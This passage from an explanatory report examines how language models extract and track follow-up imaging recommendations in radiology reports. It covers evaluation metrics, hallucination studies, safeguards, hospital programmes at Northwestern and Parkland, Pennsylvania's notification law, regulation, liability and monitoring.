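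Some test sets contain far too many positive reports. *Evaluating the Role of GPT-4 and GPT-4o* (Kanzawa, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2024) used 50 abnormal and 50 normal chest X-rays to test whether the models could identify reports that needed further assessment. The GPT-4 test that Tripathi describes also used an even split. The software in the base-rate example would have a precision of 97% on such a set, while the same software would have a precision of 63% at Northwestern's rate.

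### Why an extra item costs nothing in CLEAR's score

A scoring formula can hide inventions even when the test set is sound. CLEAR compares a list of true recommendations with the list that the software returned. For each true entry, it finds the most similar entry in the output, and then it averages those best matches:

score = (1 / number of true entries) × sum of the best similarity found for each true entry

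Similarity here measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a report might contain one true recommendation, and a model might produce either of two outputs.

| List | Entries | CLEAR's score |
|---|---|---|
| True list | "Repeat chest X-ray in 6 weeks" | |
| Output A | "Repeat chest X-ray in 6 weeks" | 1.00 |
| Output B | "Repeat chest X-ray in 6 weeks"; "CT-guided lung biopsy" | 1.00 |

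The true entry has a perfect match in both outputs, and the formula leaves out the biopsy. Reversing the direction of matching fixes this. If each output entry is scored by its best match in the true list, output A still scores 1.00, but output B scores about 0.50 because the biopsy matches almost nothing. CLEAR's published formula works like recall and the reversed one like precision, so researchers could combine them as an F1 score.

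Invented recommendations lower the score when the report contains no advice. The true list is then "N/A", so an output of "CT-guided lung biopsy" scores 0. Extra items don't lower the score only when they appear alongside correct ones, but a model could exploit this by returning every plausible action whenever it finds some advice.

Jiang and colleagues also had o1-mini compare the two lists as a whole. Its prompt allows a score of 1 only when the lists are clinically identical, so the extra biopsy should lower the score, by an amount left to the model. They report a correlation of 0.994 between these scores and the radiologists' ratings. That figure can be reproduced from four pairs of averages, for two models on locations and recommendations. It shows that o1-mini's averages rise and fall with the radiologists' averages, but not that its score drops when an invented biopsy is added to one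 report's list.

### Studies that count inventions

The most direct count of invented content comes from summaries written for patients. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed words in the impressions of CT and MRI reports, or removed parts, and had six models summarise the altered impressions in plain language. They counted any finding, description or recommendation absent from the impression as a hallucination.

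Two radiologists and GPT-5 then checked 105 summaries by GPT-5-mini, a smaller 2025 model from OpenAI. At least two of the three reviewers found a hallucination in 66 summaries. Of the 100 hallucinations in these summaries, 45 were unsupported follow-up recommendations, three times as many as the next most common type, added reasoning. Only 2 were invented diseases. Models may add advice so often because a helpful letter to a patient usually ends with a next step.

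Some of the 45 may have been as mild as a suggestion to discuss the results with a doctor, and a prompt for a friendly summary encourages additions that an extraction prompt would not. The two radiologists who checked for hallucinations also disagreed a great deal about what counted. Their agreement was 0.46 (F1 averaged over "yes" and "no"), when two people guessing independently would score about 0.5 or slightly less. The 45% is therefore a reason to look for invented advice in other systems, but a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

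Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models on a task closer to extraction. They gave the models 614 questions about 104 reports and told them to copy the exact words that answered each question or mark it unanswerable. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, so 154 had no answer in the report. A model faces the same problem when asked for the follow-up advice in a report that gives none.

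The models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions and declined between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, both from 2025, had similar F1 scores (0.717 and 0.710), but Claude gave 18 false answers and Llama gave 35. Newer models did not always give fewer false answers. Claude Opus 5, from 2026, declined the fewest answerable questions but gave 25 false answers, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

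### Safeguards and how well they work

The simplest safeguard is to make the model quote the sentence that contains the advice and have ordinary software reject the entry if the quotation is not in the report. This stops a model from returning "biopsy" when the word does not appear in the report. The software should require the whole sentence, because a model could otherwise quote "repeat X-ray" from "repeat X-ray if symptoms persist" and omit the condition. The software can also check that any number in the time frame appears in the quoted text.

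A phrase can appear word for word in a report without being a recommendation. "Chest tube in place" would pass the search, and the 13 models that Sinha and McDonald tested gave their false answers despite being told to copy exact words. The search also cannot find recommendations that a model missed. Shetty and colleagues ran a similar check on computer-written training reports and found that every labelled phrase appeared in the text, but a rough comparison with a word list suggested that 23% to 53% of the phrases that should have been labelled, depending on their type, were not.

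Changing the prompt to make a model more cautious can also make it withhold good answers. When Sinha and McDonald added an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones, the 13 models together gave 55 fewer false answers but declined 272 more answerable questions. About three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had been reasonably good. A hospital that adds "return nothing if you are unsure" to its prompt should therefore check whether recall falls.

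Running the same model several times helps only with errors that vary from run to run. If a model invented advice at random in 3% of reports, keeping only advice that appeared in at least three of five runs would cut that to about 0.03%. This would not remove an error the model made every time, such as misreading the same ambiguous sentence. Kanzawa and colleagues ran each of their models five times, which is a good way to measure how much the answers vary before relying on repetition.

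Different models are less likely to make the same mistake. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 had also answered the question. They chose the required number on half of the reports and measured the effect on the other half. False answers fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of about 17%, while wrongly declined questions rose by only 1 point. The models that had given the most false answers improved most. But the method requires 13 model calls per question. Requiring an answer from only a single second model cut false answers by about 5 points but slightly lowered F1.

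A second model can also act as a judge, checking the output against the report for unsupported advice. GPT-5 did this in a study by Paschali and colleagues, and its agreement with each radiologist on hallucinations was 0.52, slightly higher than the radiologists' agreement with each other. All of these values are close to chance, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 judged. A narrower question, such as whether a quoted sentence advises a scan, would probably get more consistent answers.

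Sending uncertain cases to people has better support. Shetty and colleagues set a minimum confidence for each type of finding and accepted a sentence automatically only if nearly all the findings in it passed. With strict minimums, the system accepted 140 of 255 test sentences and sent the other 115 for review. On a measure that counts both missed and extra findings, it scored 0.92 on the accepted sentences and 0.77 on the rest, so the confidence values identified the harder cases.

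For uncertain findings, the model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average. No confidence cutoff made the results good enough, so the researchers decided to send every sentence with such a finding to a person. Hedged recommendations might cause the same problem, and hospitals would then have to review many of them by hand.

None of these methods finds recommendations that a model misses with high confidence, so someone has to read reports the model did not flag. If the model has 97% sensitivity and 5% of reports contain a recommendation, only about one unflagged report in 615 would contain a missed one, so a random sample would have to be very large. Reading only the unflagged reports that contain words such as "recommend", "suggest" or "follow-up" would find missed recommendations faster, but not those with unusual wording.

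## Hospital use: from flagged report to completed scan

An extracted recommendation doesn't help the patient until somebody books the scan and checks that it took place. The table shows how a working system handles the advice in the kidney stone patient's report, "Recommend CT of the chest in 6 months".

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong | Who can stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report signed | The radiologist advises a chest CT in 6 months | The radiologist leaves out the advice or the date | The radiologist, if a tool asks before signing |
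| Text read | Software finds the advice | Software misses it | The referrer or the patient, by reading the report |
| Flag raised | An entry goes to a doctor's inbox or a nurse's list | The entry has the wrong scan or date | A nurse or doctor who compares it with the report |
| Clinician or patient told | The family doctor learns about the nodule | Nobody opens the message | A nurse who watches for unanswered messages |
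| Scan booked | A doctor orders the CT and a clerk books it | The order is for a different scan | The doctor who signs the order |
| Completion checked | Software finds the new CT and closes the entry | Software mistakes a chest X-ray for the CT | A person who looks before the entry closes |

A missed recommendation is the hardest of these errors to catch, because it leaves no entry to check. The patient may be the best safeguard. Patients now open nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

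### Northwestern's alerts to doctors

Northwestern Medicine began using its system in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. The system used neural networks that the team had trained on nurses' labels. It showed its output to the doctor who had ordered the scan, and radiologists did not have to change how they worked.

Within three minutes of the report, the doctor receives an alert showing the type of finding and the relevant text. The doctor can then open a set of prepared orders or choose a reason for not ordering anything. After seven days, the patient gets a letter, online or by post, advising them to contact a doctor. If the doctor has still not responded after 21 days, a team of follow-up nurses takes over.

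Alerts for emergency patients take a different route, which would suit the patient with the kidney stone. They go to each patient's primary care doctor or, if the patient has none within Northwestern, to the nurses, who contact the patient themselves.

The prepared orders can themselves be wrong. For lung findings, the suggested order is a chest CT with contrast dye, whatever the radiologist wrote. *NM Results Management AI*, Northwestern Medicine's documentation site, includes a sample report on a patient with colon cancer whose lung nodule has grown from 5 to 7 mm. The radiologist suggests a PET-CT or a tissue sample, but the site's description of the case lists a chest CT as the recommended test. A doctor who accepted the prepared order without reading the report would book the wrong scan.

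*Preventing delayed and missed care by applying artificial intelligence* (Domingo, Galal and Huang, 2022) reports that the system screened over 570,000 studies in its first 13 months and flagged more than 29,000 (5.1%) for lung findings. According to Northwestern Medicine, the rate varied by type of scan, from 33.0% of chest CTs without contrast to 1.1% of portable chest X-rays.

The software flagged a smaller share of reports overall than the test results predicted. At the 90.2% specificity the team measured on labelled reports, it would have wrongly flagged nearly a tenth of all reports without advice. The labelled collection was enriched with reports that looked likely to contain advice, so it was probably harder to classify than everyday reports. The share of live flags that were correct was therefore probably higher than the 31% calculated from the test figures.

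Doctors ignored most of the alerts. Northwestern puts the response rate at 16.9%, which came to 4,978 responses.

| Doctor's response | Number | Does it settle the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the follow-up | 1,387 | Only when the scan takes place |
| Postponed the decision | 975 | No |
| Cancer specialists already manage the patient | 904 | Yes |
| Opened the prepared orders but ordered nothing | 887 | No |
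| Not applicable to this patient | 469 | Yes |
| Passed responsibility to someone else | 258 | No |
| Follow-up done outside Northwestern | 65 | Yes |
| Patient declined | 33 | Yes |

Fewer than 5% of the lung flags therefore led to an order through the alert. The real rate of follow-up was higher, because some doctors ordered the scan in the usual way and the system did not connect those orders to the flags. The team also suspects that the alert's wording discouraged responses. The link read "Place follow-up orders", so a doctor who thought the patient needed nothing had no obvious reason to click it. Northwestern chose not to require a response because doctors already receive too many alerts.

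The system checks whether scans ordered through the alert take place and notifies the nurses if they don't. However, Northwestern's counts only cover the steps up to the order, so they do not show how many of the flagged patients had a scan, or how many would have had one without the system.

### Newer models, the same unread messages

Improving the model does not ensure that staff respond to its output. *Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings* (2026) describes five emergency departments where GPT-4o read the radiology reports from July to September 2025. The model flagged an incidental finding as needing action in 4,972 visits, about 61 a day. Staff saw the output when they discharged a patient or handed the patient over to a ward, which is the last good moment to tell the patient. They did not respond to it in 62.5% of these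 visits.

When staff responded, they marked 1,850 of 1,864 outputs as accurate, and a later review judged 11 of the other 14 technically accurate. In 89.5% of the accurate cases, staff recorded that they had told the patient about the finding. They usually copied GPT-4o's text into the record unchanged, which saves time but would also copy any mistakes.

Near-perfect agreement could mean that GPT-4o was almost always right, or that some staff clicked "accurate" without reading the report. The researchers reviewed only flagged cases, so they could not count the findings that GPT-4o missed. They conclude that the main obstacle is getting staff to use the flags. They have not yet measured whether patients completed the follow-up.

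Two programmes with high completion rates had staff dedicated to follow-up. RSNA Daily Bulletin (2022) reports on Radiology Partners, an American company that combined AI software with care navigators, staff who help patients arrange their care. Of 2,971 studies with significant incidental findings, 2,951 needed follow-up. Patients completed 43% of recommended scans at the start and 91% a year later. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the software or the navigators.

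### How Parkland's programme began

Parkland Health in Dallas built such a team before it had a language model. Its *2024 Application Summary for John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety and Quality Award* (2024) traces the programme to a 58-year-old man who came to the emergency department in 2013. A chest CT showed a lung finding that needed another scan in three months. He had several more appointments, but nobody passed this recommendation on to his primary care doctor. He returned 18 months later with cancer that had spread widely, and he died within two months.

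From 2018, Parkland's radiologists used a macro to mark reports that needed delayed follow-up. When they had time, call-centre nurses wrote to the patients. Over the first eight months, the hospital counted 601 recommendations for 330 patients. Of these recommendations, 42% led to timely follow-up without any help, and 17% were overdue with no order.

In July 2022 Parkland set up a dedicated bilingual team. The ordering doctor has a month to act. After that, a nurse reviews the case and contacts the patient, a physician enters the order remotely, and the team arranges the appointment and tracks it until the scan takes place. Staff also ask about transport and money, and social workers help patients when either is a barrier. The team intervened 827 times in 2022, compared with 290 in 2018.

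Parkland says the team now completes 64% to 91% of the outstanding cases. These figures are not directly comparable with the 42%, because that was the share of all recommendations that needed no help and because Parkland changed its counting method in 2023. Of 256 recent cases, 172 turned out to be stable, 24 benign and 11 cancer, and 8 patients needed surgery. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown how many of those cancers doctors would otherwise have found later.

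### The 2026 study of Llama 3

This process depended on radiologists remembering to use the macro, so Parkland built a second way into the queue. Alex Treacher and colleagues, who published the study in *NEJM Catalyst* in February 2026, used Llama 3 and refined its prompt on 1,000 randomly chosen orders.

They then ran it on 10,000 randomly selected radiologists' notes. Morton reports that it correctly flagged 513 studies that needed follow-up, while the radiologists' macros had flagged 83. RT Medical's *AI Agent Finds 6x More Cases Than Previous System* gives the macros' sensitivity as 16%, which implies that about 520 of the notes contained a relevant recommendation.

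During the three months of silent running, the model flagged 9,600 of more than 120,000 studies (8.0%), well above the 5.1% in the test. The higher rate would mean more work for the nurses reviewing the list.

| | Test, 10,000 notes | Silent run, 120,000 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by a macro | 0.83% | 0.95% |
| Correctly flagged by the model | 5.1% | Not known |
| All flags from the model | About 6.3%, estimated from its accuracy | 8.0% |

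Part of the gap arises because the 5.1% includes only correct flags, while the 8.0% includes all flags. Adding the estimated false alarms raises the test figure from 5.1% to about 6.3%, which closes roughly 40% of the gap.

Case mix may explain a little more. Radiologists used the macro about 15% more often during the silent run, which suggests that a few more reports needed follow-up. If correct flags rose by the same proportion, the expected total would be about 7%. But the test contained only 83 macros, and a count that small can easily differ by ten between samples, so the rise may be chance.

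The rest is most likely false alarms. A small fall in specificity, from about 98.8% in the test to 97.0% in live use, would account for the whole gap. An earlier version of the model, which Parkland tried on 1,000 studies, had a specificity of 96.7%. At that level, it would have flagged about 8% of reports if 5% contained advice.

About 64% of the silent run's flags were right if the run contained no more advice than the test, or about 74% if the macro trend was real. The estimate for the test was 82%. Reading 300 of the 9,600 flagged reports would show the true figure for the silent run to within about five percentage points.

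The study did not show that patients did better. The model ran silently, so it cannot have led to more scheduled scans, although Radiology Business writes that it did. According to Morton, the researchers want further work on whether the flagged patients complete their imaging or get better diagnoses.

Nurse staffing could become the next limit. RT Medical estimates that the model could identify 21,500 follow-up cases a year at Parkland. That matches the number it would add to those the macros already catch, for a total of nearly 26,000. If 17% of those became overdue without an order, as in 2018 and 2019, the nurses would have about 4,400 cases a year to pursue, more than five times what they handled in 2022, not counting false alarms.

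### Checking that the scan took place

A scan ordered through an alert is easy to track because the health record links the two. For other patients, software has to check whether any later report shows that the recommended follow-up was done. Park and colleagues gave their models this task for 586 reports with a recommendation. For each one, the models had to find the first later report that counted as the follow-up, or conclude that there was none.

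GPT-4o (May 2024 version) did best with the shortened input, which contained only the recommendation, the sentence before it and basic details of the scan. Its F1 of 0.832 was close to the agreement between the two student labellers (0.846).

F1 is a poor guide here because the two kinds of error have very different consequences. If software fails to recognise a scan that took place, a patient gets an unnecessary reminder. If it accepts the wrong scan, it closes the case of a patient who still needs a follow-up, and nobody checks again. Park and colleagues count a false positive when a model finds a follow-up for a patient who had none, so their precision and recall can be used to estimate how often each error occurs. The table assumes that the proportion of patients with a follow-up scan was the same in their 526 test cases as in the full collection, which gives about 374 patients with a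 scan and 152 without.

| Method | F1 | Patients without a scan it would identify (of 152) | Patients with a scan it would fail to match (of 374) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short input | 0.832 | About 94 | About 65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, short input | 0.828 | About 85 | About 62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.777 | About 64 | About 80 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on the labels | 0.738 | About 128 | About 141 |

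GPT-4o would have wrongly closed the cases of about 58 patients who had not had their follow-up scan, more than a third of all such patients. The small Llama model had a much lower F1 but would have missed only about 24 such patients. However, staff would have had to look up many more patients who had already had their scan. This extra work is probably worthwhile where a nurse checks the record before contacting anyone.

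A hospital can also rule out many wrong matches without a language model. The booking system already records the type of scan and the body part, so a simple check would have stopped GPT-4o from accepting a chest X-ray in place of a CT of the abdomen. The check needs exceptions, though, because a doctor may reasonably choose an MRI when the radiologist suggested a CT.

### What counts as closing the loop

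Quality measures turn this check into a figure that hospitals can compare. In 2022, the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* published a set of measures for completing the follow-up of non-urgent incidental findings. Deciding which outcomes count is difficult. *The Last Mile Problem in AI Radiology*, an opinion article in MedCity News, proposes that a case should end when the patient has had the examination or completed the referral, or when a clinician has recorded why the recommendation no longer needs action.

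At Northwestern, 28% of responses resolved the recommendation if only orders count, and 57% did if a recorded reason also counts, such as care by cancer specialists or a patient's refusal. As shares of all lung flags, these are about 5% and 10%. Counting only scans would push hospitals to order some that patients don't need, while accepting any recorded reason would reward clinicians for quickly clicking one. Reporting scans and recorded reasons separately avoids both problems.

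### Pennsylvania's notification law

Pennsylvania's 2018 Patient Test Result Information Act, or Act 112, requires imaging centres to notify some patients directly. The state began to enforce it in December 2019. Adam Flanders, a Philadelphia radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *Lessons learned from Pa. patient notification law*, believed it was the first state law of its kind outside mammography.

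The law applies when a scan shows a "significant abnormality", which the Pennsylvania Department of Health defines as a finding that would lead a reasonably prudent person to seek further medical care within three months. According to the law firm Stevens & Lee's summary, *Patient Test Results Information Act*, the centre must write to the patient within 20 days of sending the results to the ordering clinician. The letter gives the clinician's name, the relevant dates and a standard statement.

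The patient with the kidney stone would get no letter under Act 112, because the law exempts emergency room scans and the repeat CT is not due for six months. The law also exempts inpatient scans, ordinary X-rays and routine pregnancy ultrasounds. Because of the emergency room exemption, the law does not cover the handover from emergency department to family doctor, where advice often goes missing.

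The letter may not be very informative even for the patients it covers. A centre doesn't have to describe the abnormality or enclose the report, as the law firm Reed Smith points out in *Pennsylvania abnormal test result law combined with information blocking rule*. Radiology Business describes an experiment in which 909 volunteers received one of four versions of the notice, at different reading levels and with or without an infographic. Only about half understood that their result might be abnormal, whichever version they got.

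Software could help centres find the patients who must get a letter. The scan type and setting are already in the hospital's records, so a model only has to determine whether the finding calls for care within three months. Tripathi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this task with their 1,000 abdominal reports, half of them marked by a macro for follow-up within 90 days. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.72. It found about 320 of the 500 marked reports and flagged 66 of the other 500.

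A centre that relied on GPT-4 alone would have failed to write to 180 patients. That number may overstate GPT-4's errors, because the researchers removed the macros from the text first. If a radiologist had put the advice or its date only in the macro, the model could not have found it. Some of the 66 extra flags may also be correct, since Parkland's experience suggests that radiologists often give advice without the macro.

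The macro should stay as the first trigger, and the model should search for reports where the radiologist forgot to use it. The 20-day limit leaves time for a person to read the reports the model finds before a letter goes out.

Patients elsewhere in the United States may learn of a finding by reading the report. Federal rules against information blocking limit when providers can withhold electronic records. Some radiology groups have delayed patients' access to reports with significant findings, and Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* (2026) warns that groups that do so routinely could face scrutiny. As of July 2026, the government had not publicly penalised any provider under these rules.

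### How regulators class the software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must support a health professional's decision without analysing medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice independently. A program that copies a recommendation from a report and displays the radiologist's sentence next to it has a good case for the exemption. The Act also exempts administrative software, including some scheduling tools.

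The case for exemption weakens as the software does more. A program that reads the scan itself, like the one in *INFORM-CT*, does not qualify. Neither does one that gives medical advice directly to patients, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. A model that infers follow-up the radiologist did not recommend may qualify, depending largely on whether it shows the doctor which guideline it applied and to which finding.

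The European Union's Medical Device Regulation uses different criteria. Software that only stores records, passes them on or performs a simple search is not a medical device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a medical device in class IIa or higher, which requires a check by an independent body. Lighter rules apply to software that a hospital builds for its own use.

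A program that infers follow-up clearly provides such information. It is less clear whether a program that copies the radiologist's words does, since it adds no medical judgement but determines which patients appear on a nurse's list. If the software is a device that needs the independent check, the EU's AI Act also classes it as high-risk and requires logging, human oversight and monitoring of the system in use.

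Pennsylvania may add its own rules. In May 2026, a state House committee approved an amended version of House Bill 1925, which covers the use of AI by health facilities and insurers.

### Liability for a missed flag

If software misses a recommendation, the referrer is no less responsible than before, because they still received the report. A doctor who stopped reading reports closely because they relied on the software to flag recommendations has a weak defence when it misses one. The hospital may share the blame if it knew how often the software missed recommendations and did not tell its doctors.

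Unanswered flags are probably the greater legal risk. Each one is a dated record that the hospital had identified the patient's need for follow-up, and doctors at Northwestern did not respond to more than four in five. The 21-day handover to nurses therefore protects the hospital as well as the patient, provided the nurses have time to do the work. A hospital that turns on a sensitive model without adding staff could be in a worse legal position than one that never used a model.

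Developers can be liable too. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, people injured by defective software, including AI, can claim compensation without proving the maker was negligent. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court would still have to decide whether missing one recommendation makes a program defective, since nobody expects it to find them all.

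### Privacy

Radiology reports often contain names, dates and record numbers, and American hospitals that send them to an outside company must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Northwestern removes identifying details from reports before running its models on them in its own area of Microsoft's cloud. Its own nurses, rather than an outside service, labeled the training reports. Park and colleagues had a program and then their student annotators remove identifying details before using GPT-4o in a HIPAA-compliant environment.

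With open models such as Llama 3, a hospital can keep the text on its own computers. On the matching task, the open model GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as GPT-4o. Removing names only partly protects privacy in a tracking system, because staff eventually have to call the patient. The hospital must therefore keep a secure link between each processed report and the patient's record, and limit who can use it.

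### Monitoring after launch

A model's test results go out of date when radiologists change their templates, when the hospital buys new scanners or when a supplier replaces the model. Northwestern's team watches a dashboard of predictions and doctors' responses and manually reviews the model's performance. After switching off the adrenal alerts, the team kept that model running in the background to keep measuring its errors without sending doctors alerts.

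The share of reports that the software flags is the easiest measure to monitor because it needs no labels. Monitoring it would have shown within days that Parkland's model was flagging more in live use than in the test. Hospitals should track the share separately for each type of scan, because otherwise a busy month for chest CT would change the overall rate and look like a fault. When the rate changes, somebody still has to read a sample of flagged reports to learn why.

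Missed recommendations don't show up in that figure, but a hospital with macros can partly check for them, because the model should flag every report that a radiologist marks for follow-up. At Parkland, the macros flagged 1,145 studies in three months, which would be enough to detect a fall in recall of a few percentage points. Staff would have to remove the macro's text before running the model, as Tripathi and colleagues did, because it contains the answer. The check would still miss any weakness that affects only reports written without the macro, since radiologists who remember to use it may also word their recommendations more clearly.
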